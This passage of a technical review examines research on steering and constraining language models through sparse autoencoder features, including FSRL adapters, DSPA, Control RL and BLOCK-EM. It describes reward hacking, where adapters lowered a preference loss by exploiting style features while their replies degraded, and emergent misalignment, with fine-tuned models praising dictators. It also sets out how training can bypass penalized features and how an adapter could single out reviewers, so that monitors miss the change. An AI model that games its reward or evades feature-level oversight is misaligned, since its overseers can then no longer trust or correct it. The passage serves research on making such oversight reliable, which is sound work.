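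Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this directly. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and removed different subsets of them, leaving everything else in the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They measured a behavior, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form, for 384 subsets. They then fitted two models to 256 of these and tested the models on the other 128. If S is the set of features left in, the models are

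first order: g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ

pairwise: g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

The sums run over the features in S, except the last, which runs over pairs of features in S. The main score is the share of the variation in behavior that a model leaves unexplained.

Suppose, for example, that "warmth" alone raises flattery by 1, "agreement" alone raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5. The best first-order model of all four combinations predicts 4.25 for both together and leaves only 15% of the variation unexplained. But a reviewer who had only tested each feature separately would predict 2. A low unexplained share therefore means that some additive model fits the joint effects well, but the effect it assigns to each feature may differ from the one measured by testing that feature alone.

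The researchers tested six behaviors in each of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these 18 settings, the first-order model typically left between 1.5% and 8% unexplained. Adding pairwise terms helped in every setting and raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with the same number of random three-feature terms worked less well, so the gain didn't come only from having more terms.

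They also compared the features with random alternatives by rotating the 16 contributions within the space they span, keeping their total the same. The rotated versions were less additive in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the rotated versions left 12% unexplained, while the SAE's features left 2%. The difference was tiny in a few settings, but this comparison is better evidence than the editing scores that SAE features are more than an arbitrary way to divide up an activation.

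Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that *CorrSteer* had published for Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions for 1,024 combinations of them:

| Model of the joint effect | Unexplained share | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 64% | 0.59 |
| Pairwise | 39% | 0.78 |

Pairwise terms made predictions for new combinations worse in five of the 14 subjects. For law, the rank correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the per-subject results are noisier than the overall result.

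The 64% may overstate the problem for edits at a single layer. The 16 features are all at different layers, so an early edit changes the activations that later edits act on. Accuracy also jumps whenever the model's top choice changes, while most of the behaviors in the other tests vary smoothly. But steering pushes features beyond their normal values, and larger changes are generally less additive. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they removed, the first-order model fit better in eight of nine settings. For small edits to a smooth function, separate effects shrink in proportion to the size of the edit and pairwise effects shrink with its square, so capping edit size should make a record easier to read.

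Additivity matters more as more features are edited, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. An edit of 58 features contains 1,653 pairs. If each feature changed a behavior by 1 and each pair by an extra 0.05, the separate effects would total 58 and the pairwise effects about 83. In a test of any two of those features, the separate effects would total 2 and the pairwise effect would be 0.05, so most people would reasonably ignore it. Real pairwise effects would differ in sign and partly cancel, but training could favor combinations in which they reinforce each other.

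A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to test in advance. Reviewers could instead test pairs among the features that training had used, which is a much shorter list.

A better reconstruction would not solve this. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B and counted how often the first-order model predicted a change in the wrong direction. Reconstruction error barely correlated with these mistakes (−0.11 to −0.01, depending on the behavior). This makes sense because the error stays in place whichever features the experimenter removes. If the later layers were linear, the effects of removing features would add up exactly, even for an SAE that reconstructed activations badly.

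### Skipping edits when reconstruction is poor

Reconstruction error can still warn that a particular input is unsuitable for steering. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used it this way with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Their method amplifies whatever features are active on an image. With b as the decoder's offset and α as the strength, the steered activation before rescaling is

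x' = x + α(x̂ − b) = x + α(x − b) − αe

The middle term exaggerates how the image differs from the average one. The last term is the reconstruction error, which the edit adds to the steering, so poor reconstruction pushes the edit off its intended direction.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three collections of images and applied it to nine. They then added a gate that skips the edit if the error on an image exceeds a threshold. The accuracies below, in percent, use a threshold higher than the error on 95% of their calibration images.

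| Images | No steering | Steering | Steering with gate | Share of images steered with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 61.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 99.97% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 0.04% |
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 0% |
| Food101 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 0.02% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 63% |

The gate kept the gain on everyday objects and prevented the losses on birds and aircraft. But it lost a small gain on food and allowed steering on most satellite images, where steering did slight harm. It seems to work mainly by detecting kinds of images that the SAE handles badly. Those kinds differ from the others much more than six SAEs at the same layer differ from one another.

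A politeness system could use a similar gate to avoid editing the model's behavior on text that the SAE represents poorly. But this would relax the rule that only features may determine when an edit happens, because the gate depends on the reconstruction error. If engineers set the threshold and training can't change it, reviewers at least know what the gate responds to. Training could still produce edits that rely on the gate, such as a stronger edit that takes effect only on the text the gate lets through.

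### When an optimizer picks the features

People who pick features by hand start from the labels and then check the effects. Gradient descent instead computes how much a small increase in each feature would improve the reward, without using the labels.

This makes rare side effects matter much more. Suppose one feature in a thousand raises the politeness reward without making the assistant more polite, perhaps by making the replies flatter whoever grades them. Someone who picks 16 features by their labels has about a 1.6% chance of including one. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 16 of them, and if training can adjust every feature, it can find and strengthen them all. It can do the same with pairs of features, and there are far more pairs than single features.

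Screening the features first would help, but the screens described here test one feature at a time, on chosen prompts and at fixed strengths. Training can use other strengths, prompts and combinations. So even if every hand-picked feature in a dictionary behaved well, reinforcement learning over the dictionary's features could still produce a misleading record. Researchers could check for this by repeating the single-feature tests on the features that training favors and on a random sample from the same dictionary. If the favored features had more unlabeled side effects than the sampled ones, tests of hand-picked features would make confinement look more effective than it is.

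## Experiments that train only the adjustments to features

A few research groups have frozen a model and its SAE and trained only the rule that turns features up and down. Training can therefore affect the model only through the SAE's features.

Ferrao and colleagues ran the fullest version of this experiment, which they call Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). They trained adapters for the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. Their training data, UltraFeedback, has a preferred and a rejected reply for each prompt.

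### How the adapter chooses edits

For each token, the adapter computes a score for every feature and passes the scores through a soft threshold:

s = W_a x + b_a

v_i = sign(s_i) · max(|s_i| − τ_i, 0)

Training sets the matrix W_a, the offsets b_a and a threshold τ_i for each feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 2 raises the feature by 1.5, a score of −2 lowers it by 1.5, and a score of 0.3 leaves it unchanged. A penalty on the sum of the magnitudes in v makes more scores too small to pass their thresholds. After training, the adapter edited an average of 95 of about 65,000 dictionary features per token in the 2B model, and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9B model.

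Ferrao and colleagues also tried an early adapter that could only raise features. This restriction mainly lengthened the record of edits, to 930 features per token compared with 360 for a matching adapter that could also lower them. The loss was only slightly higher (2.71 against 2.60), which fits the geometric argument that allowing only positive adjustments is a weak constraint in a large dictionary.

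### What the training objective rewards

The adapter learns from SimPO, a method for training on preference pairs. Let a_w be the average log-probability per token that the model gives the preferred reply, and a_l the same average for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β a_w − β a_l − γ)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5.

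SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' average log-probabilities per token, with no term for staying close to the original model. Suppose a polite reply and a curt one both average −1.0, which gives a loss of about 5.0. Lowering the curt reply to −1.5 reduces the loss to 0.69. The loss is also 0.69 if the polite reply falls to −3.0 and the curt one to −3.5, even though the polite reply's tokens are then about seven times less likely on average than before.

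Although the "RL" in FSRL stands for reinforcement learning, the model never generates text during training. SimPO computes its loss on the fixed replies in the data, so an adapter can reach a low loss while making the text the model generates worse.

### The argued equivalence to weight updates

Ferrao and colleagues argue that the adapter can do what ordinary fine-tuning does, because its edits have the same form as LoRA updates. While the set of edited features stays the same, the soft threshold is a straight line, so the edited activation is

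x' = x + W_dec M W_a x + c

Here M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each edited feature and a 0 for every other, and c is a constant vector. If a later layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then

W x' = (W + W W_dec M W_a) x + W c

The edit therefore acts like a change to W whose rank is at most the number of edited features, because M has that many nonzero entries. M depends on the activation, so the change can differ from token to token.

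The derivation ignores the constraint that features can't go below zero, and it leaves out the residual connections around each layer. More importantly, it shows that feature edits resemble weight updates, but it doesn't guarantee that they can match a full fine-tune. LoRA can give every matrix in the model its own update, and the theorem that LoRA can reproduce any target model may need updates at every layer. An edit at layer 12 can affect the model only through a single added vector.

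### Lower loss, worse replies

The adapters did well on their training objective. In the table, GSM8K tests school-level math, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval is the percentage of prompts on which a judge model rates the reply above one from a reference model. "All weights" is ordinary SimPO training without an SAE.

| Model | Version | Preference loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
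|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 6.99 | 53.45 | 8.48 | 55.77 | 30.11 |
| 2B | All weights | 2.19 | 4.40 | – | 61.35 | 50.28 |
| 2B | Adapter | 2.58 | 7.05 | 0.98 | 56.10 | 41.95 |
| 2B | Adapter, no style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 2.93 | 60.13 | 42.34 |
| 9B | Original | 6.09 | 75.73 | 34.71 | 61.02 | 33.86 |
| 9B | All weights | 2.74 | 77.78 | – | 59.4 | 58.24 |
| 9B | Adapter | 2.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 62.08 | 43.69 |
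| 9B | Adapter, no style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 5.57 | 62.80 | 40.49 |

The 9B adapter reached a lower preference loss than the fully trained model, but it solved none of the math problems and lost almost every AlpacaEval comparison. Sample replies from the FSRL adapter contain words run together without spaces, many stray formatting marks, and sometimes Korean or Japanese characters.

The 2B results look different because training all the weights damaged math there too. The two full fine-tunes aren't directly comparable, though, because Ferrao and colleagues trained the 2B model themselves, while the 9B model is a checkpoint that SimPO's creators released.

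### What the record showed

To interpret the adapters' edits, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model classify the feature labels. "Alignment" features concern matters like ethics, honesty and flattery, and "style" features concern punctuation, lists, headings and other aspects of presentation. Compared with the unedited model, the adapters cut the share of active features related to alignment by about half and raised the share related to style by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model.

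Those shares don't show which edits mattered, so the researchers switched off the edits to each category and measured the preference loss again:

| Edits switched off | 2B loss | 9B loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

The style edits contributed about 37 times as much per feature as the alignment edits in the 2B model, and five to six times as much in the 9B model. After allowing for sorting errors, Ferrao and colleagues estimate that the ratios are at least about 22 and 3, respectively. They conclude that the adapters learned "style-hacking", a kind of reward hacking in which training lowers the loss by changing presentation instead of improving content.

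This is good evidence for the 2B adapter. It is weaker evidence for the 9B adapter, which kept 55% of its improvement with both categories switched off. Most of that adapter's improvement therefore came through features that the sorting put in neither category.

Some of those may have been style features that the sorting missed. In a random sample of 300 labels for the 9B model, a human annotator marked 67 as style, and the language model found only 23 of them. The language model did better on labels for the 2B model, finding 69 of 94. Its agreement with the annotator, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across the two models and categories.

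The two categories also interact. In the 9B model, switching them off separately raised the loss by 0.21 and 0.75, a sum of 0.96, but switching both off together raised it by 1.64. As with the steering tests, a reviewer couldn't get the joint effect by adding the separate ones.

Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a transparent stand-in for ordinary preference training. But the ordinary 9B fine-tune kept its math ability and the adapter lost all of it, so the two probably learned rather different things. The record is therefore direct evidence about the adapter's training but only suggestive evidence about the fine-tune's.

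### Retraining without the style features

If an engineer can identify an unwanted shortcut from the record, they should be able to block it. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not adjust any feature labeled as style. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.0 points for the 2B model and 0.7 for the 9B. AlpacaEval scores also rose, but stayed far below those of the original models.

Switching off the style edits in the finished 9B adapter raised its loss by 0.75. An adapter trained without those features from the start had a loss only 0.16 higher than the unrestricted adapter's, so training had recovered nearly four fifths of the effect through other features. In the 2B model, it recovered about half.

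The sorting missed many style features in the 9B dictionary, so some of the new path probably ran through style features with other labels. The 2B examples also suggest this. With the features labeled as style blocked, the restricted adapter still wrote more ornate replies than the original model. When asked how US states got their names, it began with "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry". The features it raised most strongly had labels about statistical notation, programming terms and software licensing.

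### Why the replies collapsed

Ferrao and colleagues suspect the cause is the missing KL penalty, a term that raises the loss as a model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. Without one, the adapter could push style features to extreme values. This is plausible because SimPO's loss doesn't penalize making both replies unlikely. They found that lowering the learning rate didn't help much, but they report no run with a KL penalty, so their explanation is untested.

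Ferrao and colleagues also blame entangled features, which serve both presentation and reasoning. On GSM8K problems, style features made up 46% of feature activity in the 2B model and 16% in the 9B model. By that measure the 9B features are less entangled, yet the 9B model lost more of its math ability. Blocking the style features restored only 18.57 of the 75.73 points the 9B model lost, so edits to other features probably caused most of the loss, although Ferrao and colleagues attribute it to amplified style features drowning out the reasoning.

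One of their early adapters complicates both explanations. Like the final version, it was trained on the 2B model with SimPO and no KL penalty, and it reached nearly the same loss (2.60 against 2.58). But it left GSM8K accuracy at 44%, compared with 7% for the final version, and edited 360 features per token instead of 95. It also used a different SAE and allowed features to go below zero, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, training can reach a low preference loss without destroying the model's math, and keeping the record of edits short may reduce the model's abilities if it forces training to make larger changes to fewer features.

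### The unrecorded trigger rule

The FSRL record lists which features the adapter changed on each token and by how much, but not why it changed them. Finding out why would require interpreting W_a, which has about 59 million unlabelled weights for the 9B model.

W_a also reads the whole activation, so the reconstruction error contributes to every score. If w_i is the row of W_a for feature i, then

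s_i = w_i · x̂ + w_i · e + b_i

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the offset is zero, the reconstruction contributes 0.3 and the error contributes 0.4. The score is 0.7, so the adapter raises the feature by 0.2. Without the error, the score would be 0.3, below the threshold, and the adapter would leave the feature unchanged. The politeness adapter could use the error to single out professional reviewers, since even a linear rule can recover much of it.

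Because the score is a sum, an experimenter could compute the error's contribution exactly for every edit, but Ferrao and colleagues don't report it. An experimenter could also record the reconstruction's contribution, since w_i · x̂ is a weighted sum of feature values plus a constant. However, about 16,000 features can trigger an edit and the same number can receive one, so a full table of the weights would have 268 million entries.

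In the printed examples, the largest edits barely depended on the prompt. The five features that the 2B adapter raised most were the same, in the same order, for questions about Broadway actors, state names and music from the 1920s. The unreadable trigger rule hardly matters for those edits, but it could matter for the many features that the adapter edits only occasionally.

A fixed edit did much worse overall than the adapter. When Ferrao and colleagues added the average difference between preferred and rejected replies to every token, the best loss on the 2B model was 5.39, compared with 2.58 for the adapter. They take this to mean that the edit has to depend on the context. But the adapter was also trained, while the fixed edit was only an average, so training may explain some of the gap.

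### Trigger rules that use only features

A simple way to get a readable rule is to let training learn one multiplier m_i per feature:

v_i = (m_i − 1) f_i

A multiplier of 1 leaves the feature alone and a multiplier of 2 doubles it. The edit depends only on the feature's own value, so the list of multipliers fully specifies when and how the edits apply. This is a severe restriction, because a multiplier has no effect where the feature is inactive. Training could strengthen a "formal greetings" feature where it is already active, but it couldn't add the feature to a reply that lacked it. If a feature never activates on the training data, its multiplier receives no gradient and never changes.

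In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) train a single vector v and add it to the feature values at every position, again keeping every feature at or above zero. The effect of that limit depends only on the feature values, so this rule is also fully readable. Unlike the fixed edits that Ferrao and colleagues tested, the vector is trained on preference pairs. The objective resembles SimPO's, but it measures each reply's probability relative to its probability under the unedited model.

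Bounhar and colleagues trained adjustments to SAE features to make Gemma 2 2B follow the norms of particular countries, such as Egypt or Nepal. The loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps. When they trained a vector directly on the activation, without an SAE, the loss was still above 0.3 after 600 steps. They attribute the difference to the SAE's cleaner features. Part of the speed may come from the optimizer, which moves each coordinate at a similar rate. The feature vector has many more coordinates than the activation, so the same step size can move the activation further.

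The trained feature vector had a smaller advantage on questions over a simpler method, a plain difference of average activations. For Portuguese-speaking countries, on questions that named the country, the trained feature vector averaged 44.0%, the plain difference 42.8%, and the vector trained without an SAE 31.2%. The objective also doesn't penalize the number of features, so the record could be very long.

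*DSPA* (March 2026) makes its edits depend on the prompt but still expresses the editing rule in terms of features. It uses one SAE at an early layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer to make the edits. It computes the rule without gradient descent. For each preference pair, it measures how much more often each later-layer feature is active in the preferred reply than in the rejected one. It averages these differences into a table A, with a row for each prompt feature and a column for each later-layer feature.

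Suppose that when prompts contain the feature "asking for feedback", preferred replies tend to use fewer filler phrases than rejected ones. The entry linking those two features is then negative. For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 most frequent features, adds up their rows and picks the 16 later features with the lowest totals. It then lowers those features on each token where they are already active. A reviewer can trace any edit back to named features of the prompt.

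The table is still long after the method drops the small entries. About 0.2% of the entries remain, or roughly 540,000 links. An individual edit is easy to trace, but nobody is likely to read the whole table.

The replies didn't collapse. MT-Bench uses a judge model to grade replies in short conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train all the weights on preference pairs:

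| Model | Measure | Original | *DSPA* | DPO | Same features on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MT-Bench | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 3.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | AlpacaEval | 17.54 | 19.30 | 15.82 | 9.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MT-Bench | 4.39 | 5.02 | 5.05 | 4.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 21.12 | 20.00 | 17.39 | 13.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 4.12 | 4.86 | 5.52 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 13.47 | 17.83 | 24.60 | 8.58 |

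*DSPA* roughly matched DPO on the Gemma models and fell well short of it on Qwen3-8B. The DPO runs had only limited tuning. The AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with those of Ferrao and colleagues, who used a different judge and different starting models.

These results show that a rule written in features can improve replies without wrecking them, but not that such a rule would stay harmless under training. Training the half million links to raise the reward might produce the same kind of shortcuts that the FSRL adapters learned.

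*DSPA* and FSRL both drew on UltraFeedback, but they adjusted different kinds of features. FSRL relied heavily on formatting features. Of the 50 features that *DSPA* was most likely to lower in Gemma 2 9B, 34 concerned conversational flow, such as hedges and lead-ins, and only one concerned structure. The two methods used different layers, SAEs and categories, and *DSPA* mostly lowers features that are already active, so a reviewer who saw only one method's record of adjustments might mistake an effect of the method for a preference in the data.

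The labels could mislead too. One of the features that *DSPA* lowered most is labeled "polite opening phrases". When a user asked for an email to a supervisor, the original model's email began "Hi there". With that feature lowered, the email began "Dear Supervisor", which most people would call more polite. The researchers picked this example by hand, and the method was also editing other features, so it doesn't prove that this feature caused the change. Another heavily lowered feature had a label about illegal or harmful activities, but the feature at the same position had a label about hedging and confusion before the researchers fine-tuned the SAE.

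### One feature per token

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) edits only one feature on each token, which keeps the record of edits as short as possible. A small network reads the activation and scores the features, and the method adds the direction of the highest-scoring feature at a strength fixed for the task. Unlike FSRL, this is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the model writes an answer and the network receives a reward if the answer is correct. On the safety tests, a classifier detects refusals, and the network receives a reward when the model refuses a harmful request or when it doesn't refuse a harmless one.

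A mask limits the choice to a small starting set plus any feature already active during the answer. A single choice per token can encode far less than an edit to 58 features. But the trigger rule is even harder to interpret than FSRL's. Its input is the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, and its network has two layers, so an experimenter can't simply split the network's scores into a part from the features and a part from the error.

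On Gemma 2 2B, most gains were small. GSM8K rose from 54.6% to 55.7%, and MMLU-Pro rose by 0.2 points. The larger gains came on BBQ, which tests for social bias, and on HarmBench, which here measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. Cho and colleagues compared the learned choice with simpler ones:

| Feature added on each token | BBQ, ambiguous questions | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.17 | 41.46 |
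| Random | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| Random, with mask | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Most active | 59.94 | 48.03 |
| Learned, no mask | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| Learned, with mask | 65.86 | 49.12 |

On BBQ, the learned choice was clearly better than the alternatives. On HarmBench, random features gave half the gain, and the most active feature came within 1.1 points of the learned choice. The original model's score varied by about 9 points across three seeds, so the single-layer HarmBench gain may be mostly noise. The same classifier provided both the training reward and the test score, which could inflate the gain further.

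The MMLU gain, from 52.1% to 55.4%, came mostly from better answer formatting. The original model sometimes answered with an asterisk or a blank instead of A, B, C or D. Forcing it to choose one of the four letters raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19% without any steering. The learned edits reached 55.55% in the matching run, only 0.36 points higher. This also casts doubt on FSRL's MMLU gains. Ferrao and colleagues measured only 30% for the same original model, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their adapter may also have improved the format of the model's answers more than the model's knowledge.

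### Attribution and steering strength

Editing one feature at one layer shows clearly what changed on each token, but it limits how much training can do. When Cho and colleagues edited a feature at every layer, the HarmBench score rose from 49.12% to 87.14%. They describe the 38-point gap as the trade-off for clean attribution.

The performance lost by editing only one layer seems to depend heavily on the task. They also tried a version that edits every layer using one shared network. It scored 71% on HarmBench, compared with 50% for the single-layer version. On the other five tests, the two versions differed by less than 1.3 points, and the single-layer version was ahead on three. Refusal may be unusually easy to strengthen by editing many layers. The multi-layer version also had more ways to exploit the classifier that graded it.

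Attributing an answer to particular features is also harder than one feature per token suggests. An answer to a GSM8K problem can run to 1,024 tokens, each with its own edit, so a reviewer may have to examine hundreds of edits made before the model states a number. To narrow the search, Cho and colleagues compared networks trained at layers 10 and 20 and looked for points where the same text led to a right answer with one network and a wrong answer with the other.

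The labels didn't help much in those cases. Using a feature for emotional relationships led to the right answer in a speed calculation, while using features for mathematical notation led to wrong answers on some arithmetic. Across the whole test, answers that used a feature labelled "mathematical operations and expressions in various forms" changed from wrong to right 19 times and from right to wrong 9 times. With a feature labelled "mathematical expressions or equations", answers changed from wrong to right once and from right to wrong 10 times. These counts come from lists of the most helpful and most harmful features, where some extreme counts would appear by chance. Even so, Cho and colleagues conclude that labels have limited value for predicting what steering will do.

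The strength of an edit also matters. Replacing the fixed strength used in training with any of three rules that varied it from token to token lowered GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to about 41%, well below the original model's. A record that listed only the chosen features would not have shown this.

### The missing tests with readers and random dictionaries

Ferrao and colleagues, Cho and colleagues and *DSPA* all inspect labels after seeing what the model does. None of them tested whether readers could predict the replies from the edits, so none measured legibility directly. Their examples suggest that readers would struggle. The FSRL adapter for the 9B model most strongly raised features for French instructions, the start of a text, health statistics, software licenses and web development. The adapted model could no longer do arithmetic, which few people would predict from that list.

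They also didn't repeat the training with a dictionary of random directions. This control matters because dictionaries with partly random directions did nearly as well in earlier editing tests. Cho and colleagues tested random features, but took them from the trained SAE, so their comparison shows the benefit of choosing features well within that dictionary and can't show whether the dictionary itself helps.

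A rough calculation suggests that random directions could work surprisingly well. The 9B model's activations have 3,584 entries. Suppose some target direction would lower the loss, and training can use the 58 of about 16,000 random directions that have the largest cosines with it, ignoring sign. Each of those cosines is only about 0.05, but the best combination of all 58 directions has a cosine of nearly 0.4 with the target. If the later layers were unaffected by the part of the edit outside the target direction, training could get the full effect by making the edit larger.

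The sparsity penalty would discourage this, because moving one unit along the target would take changes totalling about 19, compared with 1 for a feature that pointed in that direction. At the same penalty, a trained dictionary should therefore reach a lower loss than a random one if its features lie close to the directions needed to reduce the loss. If the random dictionary did just as well, FSRL's low preference loss would not be evidence that the SAE had found useful features.

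## Experiments that train the weights while holding chosen features down

The FSRL adapters could change the model only through features, and the larger one lost its math ability in the process. Other researchers let training change the weights as usual but add a penalty for moving a short list of features linked to known dangers. The most detailed evidence on whether this penalty works comes from attempts to prevent emergent misalignment.

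### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code can't be the whole cause. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

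In the politeness project, flattery learned from polite replies might similarly spread to subjects that the training data never covered.

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that steering a few SAE features could both produce and suppress emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning causes the misalignment by strengthening those features, penalizing them might prevent it.

### How BLOCK-EM selects features

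*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with an SAE of about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They wanted it to learn to give bad financial advice without misbehaving elsewhere. This is a demanding test because the behavior they wanted to keep closely resembles the one they wanted to prevent.

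They began by fine-tuning a copy of the model without any penalty, which gave them a misaligned model to study. They then used 44 prompts to choose the features:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activity differed between the original and misaligned models, and kept the 250 largest increases and the 250 largest decreases.
2. They steered with each of these features. A feature passed if pushing it in the direction of its change made the original model more misaligned, and pushing it the other way made the misaligned model less so. This left about 80 features at most.
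3. They tried each remaining feature at many strengths, found the strongest push that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

BLOCK-EM doesn't use the feature labels at any stage, so it tests whether blocking features can constrain what a model learns, but not whether a person could choose the right features by reading their labels. A company that wanted to prevent flattery this way would first have to train a model that flatters to find out which features to block.

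### The one-sided penalty

Let z_k be the value of feature k in the model during training, and z⁰_k its value in the original model on the same text. The penalty is the average, over the tokens of the training replies, of

Σ_up max(z_k − z⁰_k, 0)² + Σ_down max(z⁰_k − z_k, 0)²

where "up" stands for the chosen features that rose in the misaligned model and "down" for those that fell. As in the *Qwen-Scope* example, training adds this penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, to the usual imitation loss.

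Suppose an "up" feature has a value of 2 in the original model. Raising it to 3 during training adds 1 to the penalty, while lowering it to 1 adds nothing. With λ at 1,000, a rise of 0.1 on every token would add 10 to the loss, which is more than the next-token loss of a typical language model. At these settings the penalty is close to a prohibition, though it covers only 20 features.

### Results after one pass through the data

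Two judge models graded answers to 29 held-out prompts on unrelated subjects. The original model gave no misaligned answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of answers were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21%, and almost no answers were incoherent. With λ at 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

Much of that incoherence seems to come from the later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach and can adapt in ways that counteract it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers below, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level, even with λ at 50,000.

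Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the 20 features using the financial data, but holding them down also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad advice. Across fine-tuning on six domains with λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at giving the bad advice they were trained to give fell by about 4%. Holding down 42 features from several sources cut misalignment by at least 95% without reducing performance on the intended task. Full repeats on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen-2.5-7B gave similar results.

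Several controls suggest that the choice of features matters:

- Penalizing 20 random features did nothing. This is a weak control, since a random feature is inactive on most tokens and a penalty on it would rarely apply.
- Penalizing the 20 features that changed most, without the steering tests, helped only partly. This is better evidence, because these features do move during fine-tuning.
- Randomly swapping which features counted as "up" and which as "down" made the penalty much less effective.

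Misalignment fell sharply once the list of blocked features reached about 13. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that blocking only the last three features added had little effect. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on a group of features, so a reviewer who blocked only the three or four most suspicious ones might accomplish little.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a medical language model. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data during fine-tuning improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

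### Misalignment returns with longer training

All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so monitoring only the 20 features on the training data would not have revealed the misalignment.

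The penalty left training free to change activations in most directions. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and each feature's value depends only on the dot product of the activation with that feature's encoder direction. A change perpendicular to the encoder directions of all 20 blocked features therefore leaves their values unchanged, and such changes form a space of at least 4,076 dimensions.

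Training can even use most of a blocked feature's own direction. Let d be the feature's decoder direction and w its encoder direction, both of length one. The vector

d − (w · d) w

has no effect on the feature's value, and its squared length is 1 − (w · d)². If the cosine between w and d is 0.6, training can add 64% of the squared length of d without triggering the penalty. The later layers respond to the vector, whatever value the encoder assigns to the feature. This only shows that such routes exist. Training still has to find one that lowers the loss, which may be why the misalignment took longer than one pass to return.

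### Three explanations for the return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be true at once. The features' meanings may have drifted as the weights changed, so the penalty no longer acted on the mechanism it was meant to block. The 20 features may have covered only some of the directions at layer 20 that can cause misalignment. Finally, the later layers, which the penalty doesn't affect, may have learned to produce misaligned answers from an activation that looked harmless at layer 20.

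To test for drift, they checked how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activations as training went on. The reconstructions stayed good, which they take as a sign that the features were stable. This is weak evidence, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation well even if turning up one of its features no longer has the same effect. A stronger test would repeat the steering experiments with the original 20 features on the model whose misalignment had returned.

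In one of two tests for a bypass through the later layers, they froze layers 21 to 32 throughout the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers aren't necessary for it.

The other used activation patching, which runs two models on the same text and copies activations from one into the other. As the misaligned model generated its answer, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced its layer-20 activation for each new token with the original model's. The later layers kept their new weights, but misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and a refusal rate of 2%. So the changed later layers can't produce the misalignment without changed activations from layer 20.

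Ustaomeroglu and Qu favor the remaining explanation, incomplete coverage, and have more direct evidence for it. When they repeated the feature selection on the model whose misalignment had returned, they found new features at layer 20 that could still steer it. The new features changed misalignment by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original 20 features. They then combined features from both searches into a list of 100 and repeated the longer training, penalizing all of them. Misalignment stayed lower than with the original list across training lengths and penalty strengths.

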